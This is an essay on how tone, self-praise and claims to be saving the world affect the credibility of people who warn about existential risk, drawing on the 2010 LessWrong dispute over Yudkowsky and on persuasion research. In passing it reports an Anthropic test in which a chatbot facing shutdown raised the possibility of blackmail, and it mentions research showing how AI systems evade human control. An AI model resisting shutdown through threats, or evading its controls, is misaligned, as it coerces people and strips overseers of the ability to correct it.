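# How tone, public image and claims of saving the world affect the credibility of existential-risk advocates

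## Why does the credibility of existential-risk advocates matter, and how can it be measured?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the term its usual meaning in *Existential Risks*. He sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly, and reserved the term for those that are global and irreversible. An all-out nuclear war, an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals might qualify, but a conventional world war does not, because humanity could eventually recover. The term puts some people off. In a technical report, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford, called it jargon and recommended "extinction risk" for some occasions because it is easily understood.

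People who publicly argue for reducing existential risks include researchers, campaigners, heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and people who have quit those companies. Much of the debate about them is about them personally more than their claims. Critics ask whether they are grandiose, whether they profit from alarm, and whether they know what they are talking about. Advocates have worried about this too, at least since a 2010 dispute over whether talking about saving the world discredits the people who do it.

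### Why listeners end up judging the speaker

Someone who warns of an existential risk can't point to past cases the way a doctor who warns against smoking can point to patients. Bostrom explains that existential risks are different because people learned to handle car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by trial and error, and nobody can learn that way from an event that leaves no survivors. Bostrom (2006) later observed in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* that no existential disaster has ever happened, since we are still here. Some of these dangers have smaller versions that scientists can study, such as minor meteor impacts, which help them estimate the odds of a major one, but most have no precedent.

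Waiting to see whether a disaster happens does not show whether a warning was credible either. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which we now know was physically impossible. He argues that people must act on the probabilities they have, so a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster turns out to have been impossible. This is a sound rule for making decisions, but it makes it hard for an audience to work out whom to believe, because humanity's survival is consistent with both a sensible warning and a silly one. Betting markets don't help because, as Bostrom points out, nobody who bet on extinction could expect to collect.

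People who can't check a claim themselves usually rely on experts, but experts disagree about AI risk. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The article cites no survey for "most", and a researcher who sees no imminent danger can still fear one in twenty years. Even so, the public will not find an expert consensus on AI risk as firm as the one on smoking.

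In an unsigned post on the *Existential risk* page of EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one contributor wrote that people have nobody to turn to about AI risk. For advice on masks, they can go to the health authority or their mothers' group on Facebook, whichever they already trust, but many have only ever got a view of AI risk from films. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with what psychologists have found about when the speaker matters most.

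### What credibility is

Credibility is an audience's judgement that a speaker is both competent to know the truth and willing to tell it. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley called these two parts expertise and trustworthiness in their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*. Because both are the audience's perceptions, a fraud can have more credibility than an honest expert. Listeners can also easily see one quality in a speaker without the other. The head of an AI company clearly knows the technology but has a financial stake in what people think of it, so listeners may doubt their trustworthiness. With a campaigner at a small charity, listeners may instead doubt the speaker's expertise.

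In the classic experiment on credibility, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. The text of each article stayed the same, but the name at the bottom varied. For some students, the submarine article named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy in an earlier survey. For others, it named *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy. The students answered questions about their opinions before reading the articles, immediately afterwards, and four weeks later.

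Students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. But trusted sources changed more opinions. Hovland and Weiss subtracted the students who moved away from the article's position from those who moved towards it, and found a net shift in 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

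Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of roughly 12% and 14%, respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. The rise for distrusted sources is known as the sleeper effect, and later researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Hovland and Weiss also expected that distrust would keep lowering agreement when people cannot think of the issue without thinking of the speaker, which matters for any movement with a famous founder.

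The experiment has limits. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and they were a captive audience. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, although Oppenheimer and *Pravda* surely also differed in perceived expertise. And because no article came from a neutral source, we can't tell whether trust helped persuasion or distrust hurt it. The difference matters to advocates because earning trust and avoiding distrust take different efforts.

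*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) gives better evidence of how much credibility affects persuasion. It pools 53 sets of data, with about 4,500 participants in all, from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message. The effect size, *d*, is the difference in persuasion between a credible and a non-credible source, in standard deviations. Across all the data, the average difference was 0.35 right after the message and 0.21 at the later test, about two weeks afterward. Among people with no prior attitude to the topic and little or moderate knowledge of it, the difference was 0.75 immediately and 0.35 later. Among people who already had an attitude, the immediate difference was 0.33 for the less knowledgeable and 0.24 for the well informed.

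People hearing for the first time that AI might kill everyone are probably more like the 0.75 group, whose topics included fictitious products and obscure foreign disputes, than like people hearing another speech on gun control. This is an inference, since none of the pooled experiments concerned extinction. If it is right, the speaker's credibility matters most when people first hear the claim and less once they have made up their minds. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that highly credible sources are generally more persuasive but become a liability under certain conditions.

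### Who is warning, and whom they want to reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the oldest organisation in the AI dispute, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, later supplied much of the money and staff for existential-risk work.

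The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade, wealthy donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. People trained with that money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Newer campaigns are aimed at the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators to make videos about the danger, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects in about a year. Jeffrey Ladish founded Palisade Research to show policymakers how AI systems can evade human control, but decided after a couple of years that there was plenty of research and that the field lacked people to explain it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, studies what the public thinks about the issue.

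Leaders of AI companies also issue warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Another post on the EA Forum describes critics who say executives talk up extinction to attract investment, distract from present harms or shape regulation in their favour. The poster disagrees but accepts that incentives probably influence what executives say. Campaigners face some of this suspicion too. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and political groups with industry backing accuse the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour that company.

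These advocates face at least four audiences. Potential researchers can follow a technical argument and will want one. Donors want some sign that their money would make a difference. Officials need a policy they can defend to voters and colleagues. The public mostly has other worries. In Seismic's research, existential risk ranked last among people's potential concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. An approach that works on one group may well fail with another. Ladish told a gathering of video creators that terms such as "mesa-optimizer", which researchers use for a trained system that pursues goals of its own, mean nothing outside the field.

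### What counts as success

A warning can win attention, change beliefs, raise trust in the speaker, build support for a policy or get somebody to act, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, students who read the submarine article as *Pravda*'s work got slightly more of the facts right than those who read it as Oppenheimer's (3.72 answers out of four, against 3.48), but their net change of opinion was zero, against 36% for Oppenheimer's readers. The groups were small (36 and 25 students), so the difference in learning means little, but the *Pravda* group had clearly taken in the article without being persuaded by it overall.

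The figures campaigners have today mostly measure attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views. The view count doesn't measure whether those viewers came to trust him more or less.

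### What the kinds of evidence are good for

The table lists eight kinds of evidence on these questions, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest for finding out whether a way of speaking changes what people think or do. In a MaxDiff test, people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling message from small sets. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages.

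| Kind of evidence | What one can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | That a reaction can occur at all | How common it is, and what caused it |
| Historical case | How a reputation fared over years, with real stakes | How another speaker or tone would have done |
| Poll | How many people hold a view at one moment | Why they hold it, and what would change it |
| Focus group | The words, reasons and objections people come up with | How many others share them |
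| MaxDiff | Which messages people call most compelling | Whether hearing any of them has an effect |
| Before-and-after survey | Whether answers shift once people have heard a message | Whether they would have shifted anyway |
| Survey experiment | Whether one message shifts answers more than another | Whether the shift lasts, and whether people would listen by choice |
| Field result | What people do outside a study: watch, give, sign, vote | The cause, unless chance decided who got the message |

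This order changes for other purposes. A campaigner who doesn't know why people react badly to a phrase will learn more from one focus group than from a large experiment that tests the wrong phrases. Historical cases are the only way to follow a reputation over decades, because psychologists can't keep subjects in a study that long.

The bottom row needs the most careful interpretation. A field trial that randomly assigns messages is stronger evidence than anything in the rows above, but most field results are raw counts, which are much weaker evidence of persuasion than a decent survey experiment. Anecdotes also mislead. Ladish says that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they usually want to hear more. He may be right, but people who found him alarming may have politely moved away without telling him.

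ControlAI's viewing figures are enough, even without a control group, to show that working with a known creator extends a campaign's reach. Its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos of 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an outside creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, drew 1.8 million. These figures don't measure whether viewers believed the message. Hank Green, the man behind SciShow, did the paid post for ControlAI but told the newspaper that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

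## Do claims to be saving the world discredit the people who make them?

In August 2010, a graduate student in mathematics accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of increasing existential risk by the way he talked about himself. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) appeared under the name multifoliaterose on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had helped to found. The student agreed with the Singularity Institute that far too few people took existential risk seriously. But he thought its staff were putting off the people who could help, so much so that donating to the institute probably did more harm than good.

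### How a true claim could raise the risk

He gave the example of Yudkowsky saying that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up", since Yudkowsky knew of nobody at the time who could take over the project. Listeners could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, although he did not say so, because he had described the planet's safety as depending on one project that only one known person could lead.

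Multifoliaterose starts from the premise that listeners can't check such a claim. To verify it, a stranger would have to know how likely AI is to destroy humanity, whether SIAI's research could prevent that, and whether anyone else could do the research. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been publishing the evidence since 1997, in at least ten novels' worth of writing. Multifoliaterose had read about a thousand pages of it and found plenty of insight but no support for the claim. Whoever was right about the writings, few people will read that much to check a speaker's claim about his own importance.

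Listeners who can't check someone's claim to be saving the world start to wonder why he makes it, and an obvious answer is that he wants attention or wants to feel important. Multifoliaterose quoted Yvain, another LessWrong writer, on why people believe conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks even though most of society thinks less of them for it. Yvain's explanation was that believers get to feel they have worked out a secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. A person who says he is protecting the planet from a danger that governments ignore can look much the same to outsiders. Multifoliaterose thought people are particularly hostile to anyone they suspect of claiming more status than they deserve. He had often heard people ridicule Yudkowsky, and he interpreted this as an attempt to lower Yudkowsky's status.

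The dislike then passes to the cause through spillover, the transfer of a judgement about one person to the cause or organisations linked with that person. Yvain had compared the brain to a forum where people vote things up and down. In this comparison, a listener who votes down Yudkowsky's claims and knows that he campaigns against existential risk also votes down existential risk as a cause. People who have never heard Yudkowsky speak may also avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with claims that sound crazy. If the claim to be saving the world turns away more help than it attracts, the risk goes up, even if everything the speaker said was true.

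Multifoliaterose therefore proposed that donors withhold their money and tell SIAI they would fund it if and only if it required its staff to be very careful about making claims that people find hard to believe. He acknowledged that Carl Shulman, who worked with SIAI, thought the institute had somewhat harmed the cause's image but had done more good than harm overall. Even if Shulman was right, multifoliaterose argued, a conditional offer would achieve more than an unconditional gift because it would reduce the harm while keeping the good.

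The evidence for all this was weak. Multifoliaterose said that most of the smart people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and he believed they had become less interested in existential risk as a result. He did not say he had known their earlier views, and some of them might never have cared about the subject. One commenter said they had rarely seen a negative reaction to Yudkowsky, and never in person. Somebody replied with hostile remarks that academics concerned with existential risk had made in the previous few weeks. One of them admitted to an "extreme distaste" for Yudkowsky that made it hard to cooperate with any organisation he belonged to.

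That remark shows that the academic's dislike of Yudkowsky had spread to his organisation, but the academic was still concerned about existential risk. Multifoliaterose's argument requires the dislike to spread to the cause itself, which is least likely among people who already care about it. Another remark from the same batch was that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. He replied that he had written his first at the age of five or six. He added that many of these reactions rested on false information, so people could not simply be responding to things he had done and could control. If so, a more modest manner would have prevented only some of the hostility.

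### What the replies disputed

One commenter granted that Yudkowsky might put many people off but denied that this mattered much. The commenter wanted "a few really good rationalists as allies" more than a large number of mediocre ones who would think the idea was cool and do nothing, and cared mainly about the top 5% of the audience. The commenter was apparently Yudkowsky himself, since the people who answered discussed his fundraising and his habit of saying strange things. As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar went further and thought that anyone such remarks could drive away was too irrational to be worth having.

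Multifoliaterose replied that he had the impression Yudkowsky alienated excellent people too, and more often than most speakers do. He also thought it reasonable for a busy person to dismiss a stranger they had heard mostly bad things about, since nobody has time to read everyone. Other commenters pointed out that voters, members of Congress and wealthy donors have power over the outcome however well they reason, and thought a hundred million dollars from an irrational donor would still help.

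The answer depends on what the advocate is trying to do. In 2010 SIAI hoped that a small team would work out how to build a safe superintelligent machine, and for that a few brilliant recruits might well be worth more than the goodwill of thousands. Public opinion matters far more to a movement that wants governments to act. In the early 2020s Yudkowsky said he no longer expected the technical work to be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world. The organisation then needed the support of a wide audience, which made the case for ignoring 95% of it much weaker.

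Other commenters thought that toning down the claims would hurt credibility more than it helped. One of them said that when he watched Yudkowsky's recorded debates, he used to wait nervously for Yudkowsky to back away from something that sounded mad. Instead Yudkowsky answered directly and seemed quite reasonable. The commenter said he would have stopped listening if Yudkowsky had been evasive. Another asked what Yudkowsky should tell a donor who wanted to know whether SIAI's work did more good than anyone else's. Multifoliaterose replied that organisations normally disclose some things only when asked. He added that a charity can make the best case for the next donation without being the most important project in the world. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, objected on principle. He argued that people can't choose how confident they are, so anyone who shows less confidence than they feel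 is lying.

The most damaging reply to both sides came from a reader who agreed that SIAI had an image problem but thought it was a symptom of too little expert criticism. This reader saw no reliable way to predict when technologies that didn't yet exist would arrive, and thought an institute worried about AI should be in close touch with computer science departments. The reader argued that people who study epidemics come across better to the public because their ideas have already survived criticism from peer reviewers and government funders. If the reader is right, advice about tone won't help much. An institute that sounded modest but didn't submit its arguments to experts would still lack that criticism, and listeners would find the lack harder to notice.

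JRMayne, another commenter, took Yudkowsky's statements to mean that Yudkowsky considered himself the most important person in human history. He thought this so badly mistaken that it lowered his estimate of SIAI's chances of achieving anything. He would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped making such statements, "because it appears he'll still be thinking those things", which undermined the proposal to withhold donations. Multifoliaterose thought the statements caused harm that better discipline could remove, but JRMayne saw them as useful information about Yudkowsky's judgement. On his view, a donor who paid SIAI to keep quiet would be paying it to hide that information. Yudkowsky protested that people had confused what somebody might read into his words with what he had claimed.

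A commenter offered a rival explanation of why the claims annoyed people, which was that "value to humanity" depends on what one values. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live, as Bostrom does in his work on the distant future, will rank preventing extinction far above relieving poverty now. Most people don't share that view, so they may hear the claim as an attack on their own values, much as some people resent vegetarians. Multifoliaterose agreed completely. If this explanation is right, even a speaker without vanity would provoke some hostility by saying that this cause matters more than the listener's.

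The poster orthonormal suggested that donors who mainly wanted an academically respectable account of existential risk should give to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. SIAI worked on one specific and radical idea, which made it more likely to be dismissed, but orthonormal thought SIAI was right to work on it if that idea was the most important one. This division of labour answers the complaint only if the public distinguishes between the two organisations, and multifoliaterose's worry was that it would not.

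### The critic's own tone

About four days later, multifoliaterose made the criticism much more personal in *The Importance of Self-Doubt*. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky believed he was at least nearly the most important person in human history, and that Yudkowsky's failure to deny it had strengthened this impression. He argued that no one could have good reason to believe that about themselves unless they had already changed humanity's fate in some obvious way. He also wrote that most people he knew outside LessWrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought he had delusions of grandeur, and he saw unsettling parallels between LessWrong and the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand.

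He acknowledged that he was susceptible to the problem himself. He said that for a time in high school he had believed that God had planned for him to save the human race. His remedy was for people to take pride in doubting themselves. He reasoned that because people ordinarily interpret events in whatever way makes them feel best about themselves, they will accept bad news about their own importance only if doing so makes them feel good in some other way. Yudkowsky had advised the opposite, telling readers to take no pride in confessing their flaws and to get on with fixing them.

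A reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly expressed doubts about his own abilities in an earlier essay. Multifoliaterose added this to his post and said that it made him much less sure of his accusation. In the comments, someone who appears to have been Yudkowsky also wrote that he did not think of himself as the protagonist, "because the world is not a story, and does not have a plot". This left open how important he thought his work was.

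On 1 October 2010, multifoliaterose listed his mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had paid too little attention to how he came across, which was the same thing he had told SIAI to work on. He had begun posting during the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer, and some readers took this for an ambush. He had said little about what he admired in SIAI. When readers criticised his first posts, he assumed bad faith and kept writing while upset, putting his need to express himself ahead of his purpose. He had also made personal criticisms before trying gentler approaches.

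Multifoliaterose had also stated an extreme view before giving any reasons for it, which he had criticised Yudkowsky for doing. In a comment he had put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in a successful project to build safe AI at less than one in a billion. Readers who thought the project promising found this absurd, and he now believed that he should have given his reasons first. A speaker who does this sounds less certain at the outset without hiding anything, and multifoliaterose offered it as an answer to Nesov's charge that showing less confidence means lying. It is probably the most useful advice to come out of the dispute, because it does not require the speaker to drop a claim or pretend to doubt it. But speakers can't always control the order, because anyone can quote the conclusion of a careful talk on its own, as multifoliaterose had done with the meteorite remark.

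After his posts, he talked at length with Shulman and found that he had also misunderstood some of SIAI's policies and had not known about some of its work, which he judged valuable. He concluded that he should have shown his drafts to a supporter of SIAI before publishing. In February 2014 he added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still considered his concerns legitimate, but less important than he had thought, and said they did not apply to MIRI as it was by then. He had withdrawn his estimate of how much the problem mattered at SIAI but kept his argument about how grand claims can do harm.

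The episode also showed that a warning about a cause's reputation can affect that reputation. One commenter soon found that the original post ranked eighth on Google for "existential risk", and it shortly rose to seventh. It ranked first for "singularity existential risk". Another commenter disliked the idea that newcomers would find an attack on SIAI before an explanation of the danger. Multifoliaterose was puzzled by the ranking and did not think his post would make readers less interested in existential risk.

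### What the institute changed

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director, took up the complaint in a LessWrong post, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. He accepted that the institute seemed too arrogant and perhaps was, and asked readers for the worst examples and for advice. He also quoted a friend who said that boasting is taboo among academic mathematicians, because they expect people's achievements to show their ability. The friend had taken Yudkowsky's claims of great mathematical ability, without technical publications to match, as a sign that he did not know the field, and had put off donating for that reason. This is another anecdote about the kind of audience multifoliaterose had described, but it identifies the problem more exactly. The friend objected to the gap between the claims and the record more than to the ambition.

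Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, that May. Most of it concerned SIAI's arguments. He thought a machine built to pursue even a carefully chosen goal would be extremely dangerous, and that SIAI had paid too little attention to the possibility of AI that gives advice and leaves the action to people. He also assessed the organisation and recommended against donating to it. One of his reasons was that its staff seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, without the accomplishments or outside endorsements to support that belief.

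Multifoliaterose had raised a similar point in another August 2010 post. Yudkowsky had told a sceptic that the sceptic's smart friends fell far short of LessWrong's standards of rationality, which multifoliaterose took as an appeal to authority. He responded with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his research institute in 1970 and founded a group campaigning for the survival of humanity. Grothendieck achieved little in politics, and an acquaintance recalled that his behaviour antagonised even people who shared his views. A defender of Yudkowsky objected that Yudkowsky had been talking about rationality, not intelligence. But outsiders have even fewer ways to check a claim to be unusually rational than a claim to be a great mathematician.

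Muehlhauser conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism of the organisation, while Yudkowsky contested the argument about AI that only gives advice. Muehlhauser had already begun publishing monthly progress reports, was preparing a website with SIAI's strategic plan and tax filings, and had co-written a paper that set out much of SIAI's reasoning in ordinary academic form. These steps addressed the missing evidence, but multifoliaterose had originally asked for more careful talk.

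The institute had a new name and a narrower job by October 2013, when a MIRI representative spoke with Karnofsky in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The representative said that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategic research, community-building and rationality training, but that other groups now did those things and MIRI would concentrate on technical research. One reason was that academics were much more interested in its technical work than in its strategic work, but the representative said there were many others. The change is consistent with the critics' advice, but that doesn't show that the critics caused it. There is also no evidence of how many sceptics it won over.

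### Counting the people won and the people repelled

An invented example helps show where the two sides disagreed. Suppose an advocate can give 1,000 listeners either a modest pitch or a grand one. The modest pitch wins 10 supporters and repels 20 people. The grand pitch wins 15 and repels 120. In both cases, everyone else forgets the pitch. The grand pitch wins 5 more supporters but repels 100 more people, so it is better only if repelling one person does less than one twentieth as much harm as winning one supporter does good.

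| Harm from one repelled listener (*c*) | Value of the modest pitch | Value of the grand pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1/100 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 1/20 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 5 | −15 |

A newcomer to LessWrong in effect put *c* at zero. He suggested that, for fundraising, someone who thinks you are nuts is no worse than someone who has never heard of you, so provoking strong reactions in both directions can help. Someone replied that the opinions of legislators, funding agencies, investors and students choosing a career could all matter a great deal. Multifoliaterose's most serious charge was that supporting SIAI did more harm than good. This corresponds to a *c* above one eighth, where the grand pitch becomes worse than saying nothing.

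The modest pitch wins only one listener in a hundred, so when an average listener is repelled and merely drops out, the cause loses about a hundredth of a supporter. At that rate of loss, the grand pitch is clearly better. For the loss to reach one twentieth of a supporter, the people who leave must be about five times as likely as average to have become supporters, or each of them must put off about four others. Multifoliaterose made a claim of each kind. He said the people he saw turning away were talented mathematicians, and he thought their scorn made others avoid the subject. His argument depends much more on those two claims than on the observation that grand talk annoys people.

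Yudkowsky's preference for the top 5% would make some supporters count for more than others. If each person won by the grand pitch were worth two of those won by the modest one, the grand pitch would be better for any *c* below one fifth. But the audience of 1,000 includes 50 top listeners, and if the pitches repel them at the same rate as everyone else, the grand one drives away 6 of them and the modest one drives away 1. Caring only about the best people is therefore no reason to ignore the repelled, unless the best people are harder to repel. Vassar assumed they were, but multifoliaterose's experience suggested otherwise.

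Those who feared hypocrisy would dispute the figures for the modest pitch. If listeners noticed that the speaker was holding something back, and 70 left instead of 20, the grand pitch would be better for any *c* up to one tenth. The critics who asked for evidence would object to treating every supporter as a gain. If SIAI's research was never going to work, the listeners who left had judged it correctly, and those who stayed could have done more good by giving their money elsewhere.

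Nobody in the dispute had figures for any of this. SIAI could count its donors and conference attendees, but it had no similar way to count people who lost interest after hearing one remark about saving the planet. Experiments on self-praise can supply part of the missing data, because they also record the reactions of listeners who would otherwise have left without saying why.

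## How do audiences react to self-praise, moral claims and certainty?

People who claim to be saving the world are praising themselves, can sound as if they are reproaching everyone doing something else, and usually speak with great confidence. Psychologists have tested in experiments how people react to each of these, though mostly with small everyday cases such as a $20 donation.

### Boasting about good deeds

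*The Braggart's Dilemma* (Berman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) reports seven studies on how people judge those who advertise their own good deeds. In the first, 201 Americans read about a colleague named Jeff. Half read that they had watched Jeff give $20 to a food bank, and the other half read nothing about a donation. Everyone then saw a Facebook post in which Jeff either announced the donation or said he was going to his favourite restaurant. Participants rated how altruistic he seemed on a seven-point scale made up of twelve traits, such as "sincere" and "selfish".

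| What participants knew beforehand | Jeff posts about the donation | Jeff posts about the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a donation | 5.38 | 4.63 |
| They had watched him donate | 5.24 | 5.72 |

People who had not seen the donation learned something good about Jeff from his post, but those who had seen it learned only that he wanted others to know, and they rated him about half a standard deviation lower. Berman and colleagues found almost the same pattern among 148 university students when Jeff wore a button about his donation.

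How much a speaker can gain from self-praise also depends on what people already assume about them. In another of the studies, 218 students imagined meeting Jeff at a dinner party, where he mentioned either the weather or an afternoon he had spent volunteering at a soup kitchen. When Jeff was an investment banker, mentioning the soup kitchen raised his rating from 4.44 to 4.95. When he was a social worker, mentioning it made no real difference (5.60 without the remark and 5.52 with it). By the same logic, the head of an AI company might gain from mentioning work on safety, but a full-time campaigner against extinction would gain little from calling the work noble, because people already assume that from the job.

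The penalty shrinks when the speaker has some other reason to bring up the deed. Berman and colleagues gave 300 Americans a scenario in which they watched Jeff give $20 to the Red Cross, then showed each person one of three posts by him. Jeff's rating was 5.80 when he posted about going to the movies, 4.95 when he announced the donation, and 5.51 when he announced it and told readers to donate too. The request to donate removed about two thirds of the penalty. Earlier experiments also found that listeners are less suspicious of a boast when it answers a question.

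These results favour "we're working on this and we need your help" over Yudkowsky's remark about who would see the planet through to safety if a meteorite hit him, in which he asked nothing of his listeners. They also give some support to multifoliaterose's view that an organisation can hold back certain claims until somebody asks.

Berman and colleagues found that people who boast about a personal achievement do not lose credit for it, because someone can want attention and still be an excellent researcher. Wanting attention conflicts much more directly with wanting only to help. Boasting by itself could therefore explain why some critics doubted Yudkowsky's motives, but it does not explain well why others doubted his mathematics. Those critics had seen no technical publications from him, which is a simpler reason for their doubt.

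None of this reliably changed what people said they would do. In the food-bank studies, Jeff's boasting had no significant effect on how likely participants said they were to donate. Jerry Richardson and colleagues, whose work Leventry summarised for Cornell University, cite research suggesting that sharing stories of one's own giving on social media increases donations. A boast can therefore lower people's opinion of the speaker without hurting the cause, and may help it.

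Speakers may not notice how their boasting hurts them. *You Call It "Self-Exuberance"; I Call It "Bragging"* (2015) proposes that self-promoters wrongly project their own feelings onto their listeners, and so misjudge the line between sharing good news and bragging.

### Resentment of people with moral reasons

In 2010, one commenter compared the annoyance at SIAI's claims to some people's resentment of vegetarians. Minson and Monin (2011) studied that resentment in *Do-Gooder Derogation*. They asked 47 students who ate meat to write down three words about vegetarians and to guess how vegetarians would rate the morality of various people. Almost half (47%) wrote at least one negative word, nearly always about character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying".

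On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. The bigger the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52). These expectations may be very different from what vegetarians actually think, so an audience can resent a speaker for a judgement the speaker never made.

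Minson and Monin tested whether feeling judged causes the resentment by having 255 meat-eating students rate vegetarians on ten traits. Some gave their ratings straight away, and others first considered how vegetarians would judge them. The second group's ratings were slightly harsher, averaging 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse. Both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, so "derogation" is a strong word for this result.

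The students who thought about being judged before rating vegetarians were also, if anything, less pro-meat than the other group (4.92 against 5.15 on a scale of pro-meat attitudes). Within each group, however, students who rated vegetarians more harshly tended to be more pro-meat. Minson and Monin had not predicted the difference between the groups, and it was only marginally significant. They suggest that the other group may have defended meat more strongly because those students thought about being judged after they had rated vegetarians, just before the questions about meat, and could no longer respond by marking vegetarians down. If the result holds up, a moral reproach can make people like the messenger less but also resist the message less, whereas Multifoliaterose had assumed that dislike of the messenger would turn people against the cause.

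Whether people resent a moral stand also seems to depend on what they have done themselves. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in which the evidence in a police line-up pointed to the only Black suspect. Observers liked a peer who called the task offensive and refused to accuse anyone more than a peer who accused the suspect. But participants who had just accused the suspect themselves disliked the peer who refused. If people react the same way to criticism of AI, moral criticism of building it will annoy the engineers who build it more than it annoys the public, which is a problem for a movement that wants to recruit them.

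The kind of moral reason an advocate gives may matter too. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019), a conference poster, reported that people expected more reproach from a vegan who talked about duties than from one who talked about consequences, and liked the duty-minded vegan less. This suggests that "building this is wrong" will cause more resentment than "building this could kill people", but one poster about vegans is weak evidence. *No good deed goes unpunished* collects cases in which generosity backfires. People often refuse offers of help and dislike whoever made them, and players in laboratory games sometimes punish the most cooperative members of their group.

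### How far this applies to saving the world

None of the speakers in these experiments claimed to be saving the world. Jeff gave away $20, and the vegetarians were a group rather than individuals. The difference in scale matters because nobody had reason to doubt Jeff's donation, so people could learn something good about him from his post. A stranger's claim to be protecting humanity reflects well on the stranger only if listeners accept that humanity is in danger and that the stranger's work helps. Sceptical listeners may therefore feel all the suspicion that boasting causes and give the speaker no credit. They may also conclude that the speaker is deluded, which nobody would think of Jeff.

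Listeners who already believe in the danger might not hear a claim to be saving the world as a boast, just as few people mind a firefighter saying that the job is to save lives. If so, the claim would hurt a speaker's credibility on television but not at an AI safety conference, and speakers who spend most of their time at conferences would be slow to find this out.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run and would begin to supply the figures that both sides lacked in 2010. Researchers could give everyone the same warning from the same invented speaker. Some listeners, chosen at random, would also hear the speaker say that this is the most important work anyone is doing, while the others would hear a plain description of the job. The researchers would need to measure trust in the speaker, belief in the danger and willingness to help separately, to see whether any loss of trust also reduces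 belief and willingness to help. They would also want to analyse believers and sceptics separately.

### Confidence before and after a mistake

Many advocates state their fears with great confidence, and there is evidence that confidence can raise a speaker's status. In six studies published in 2012, the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that people who overrated their ability gained status in groups. Overconfident people spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference, and others took this behavior for competence.

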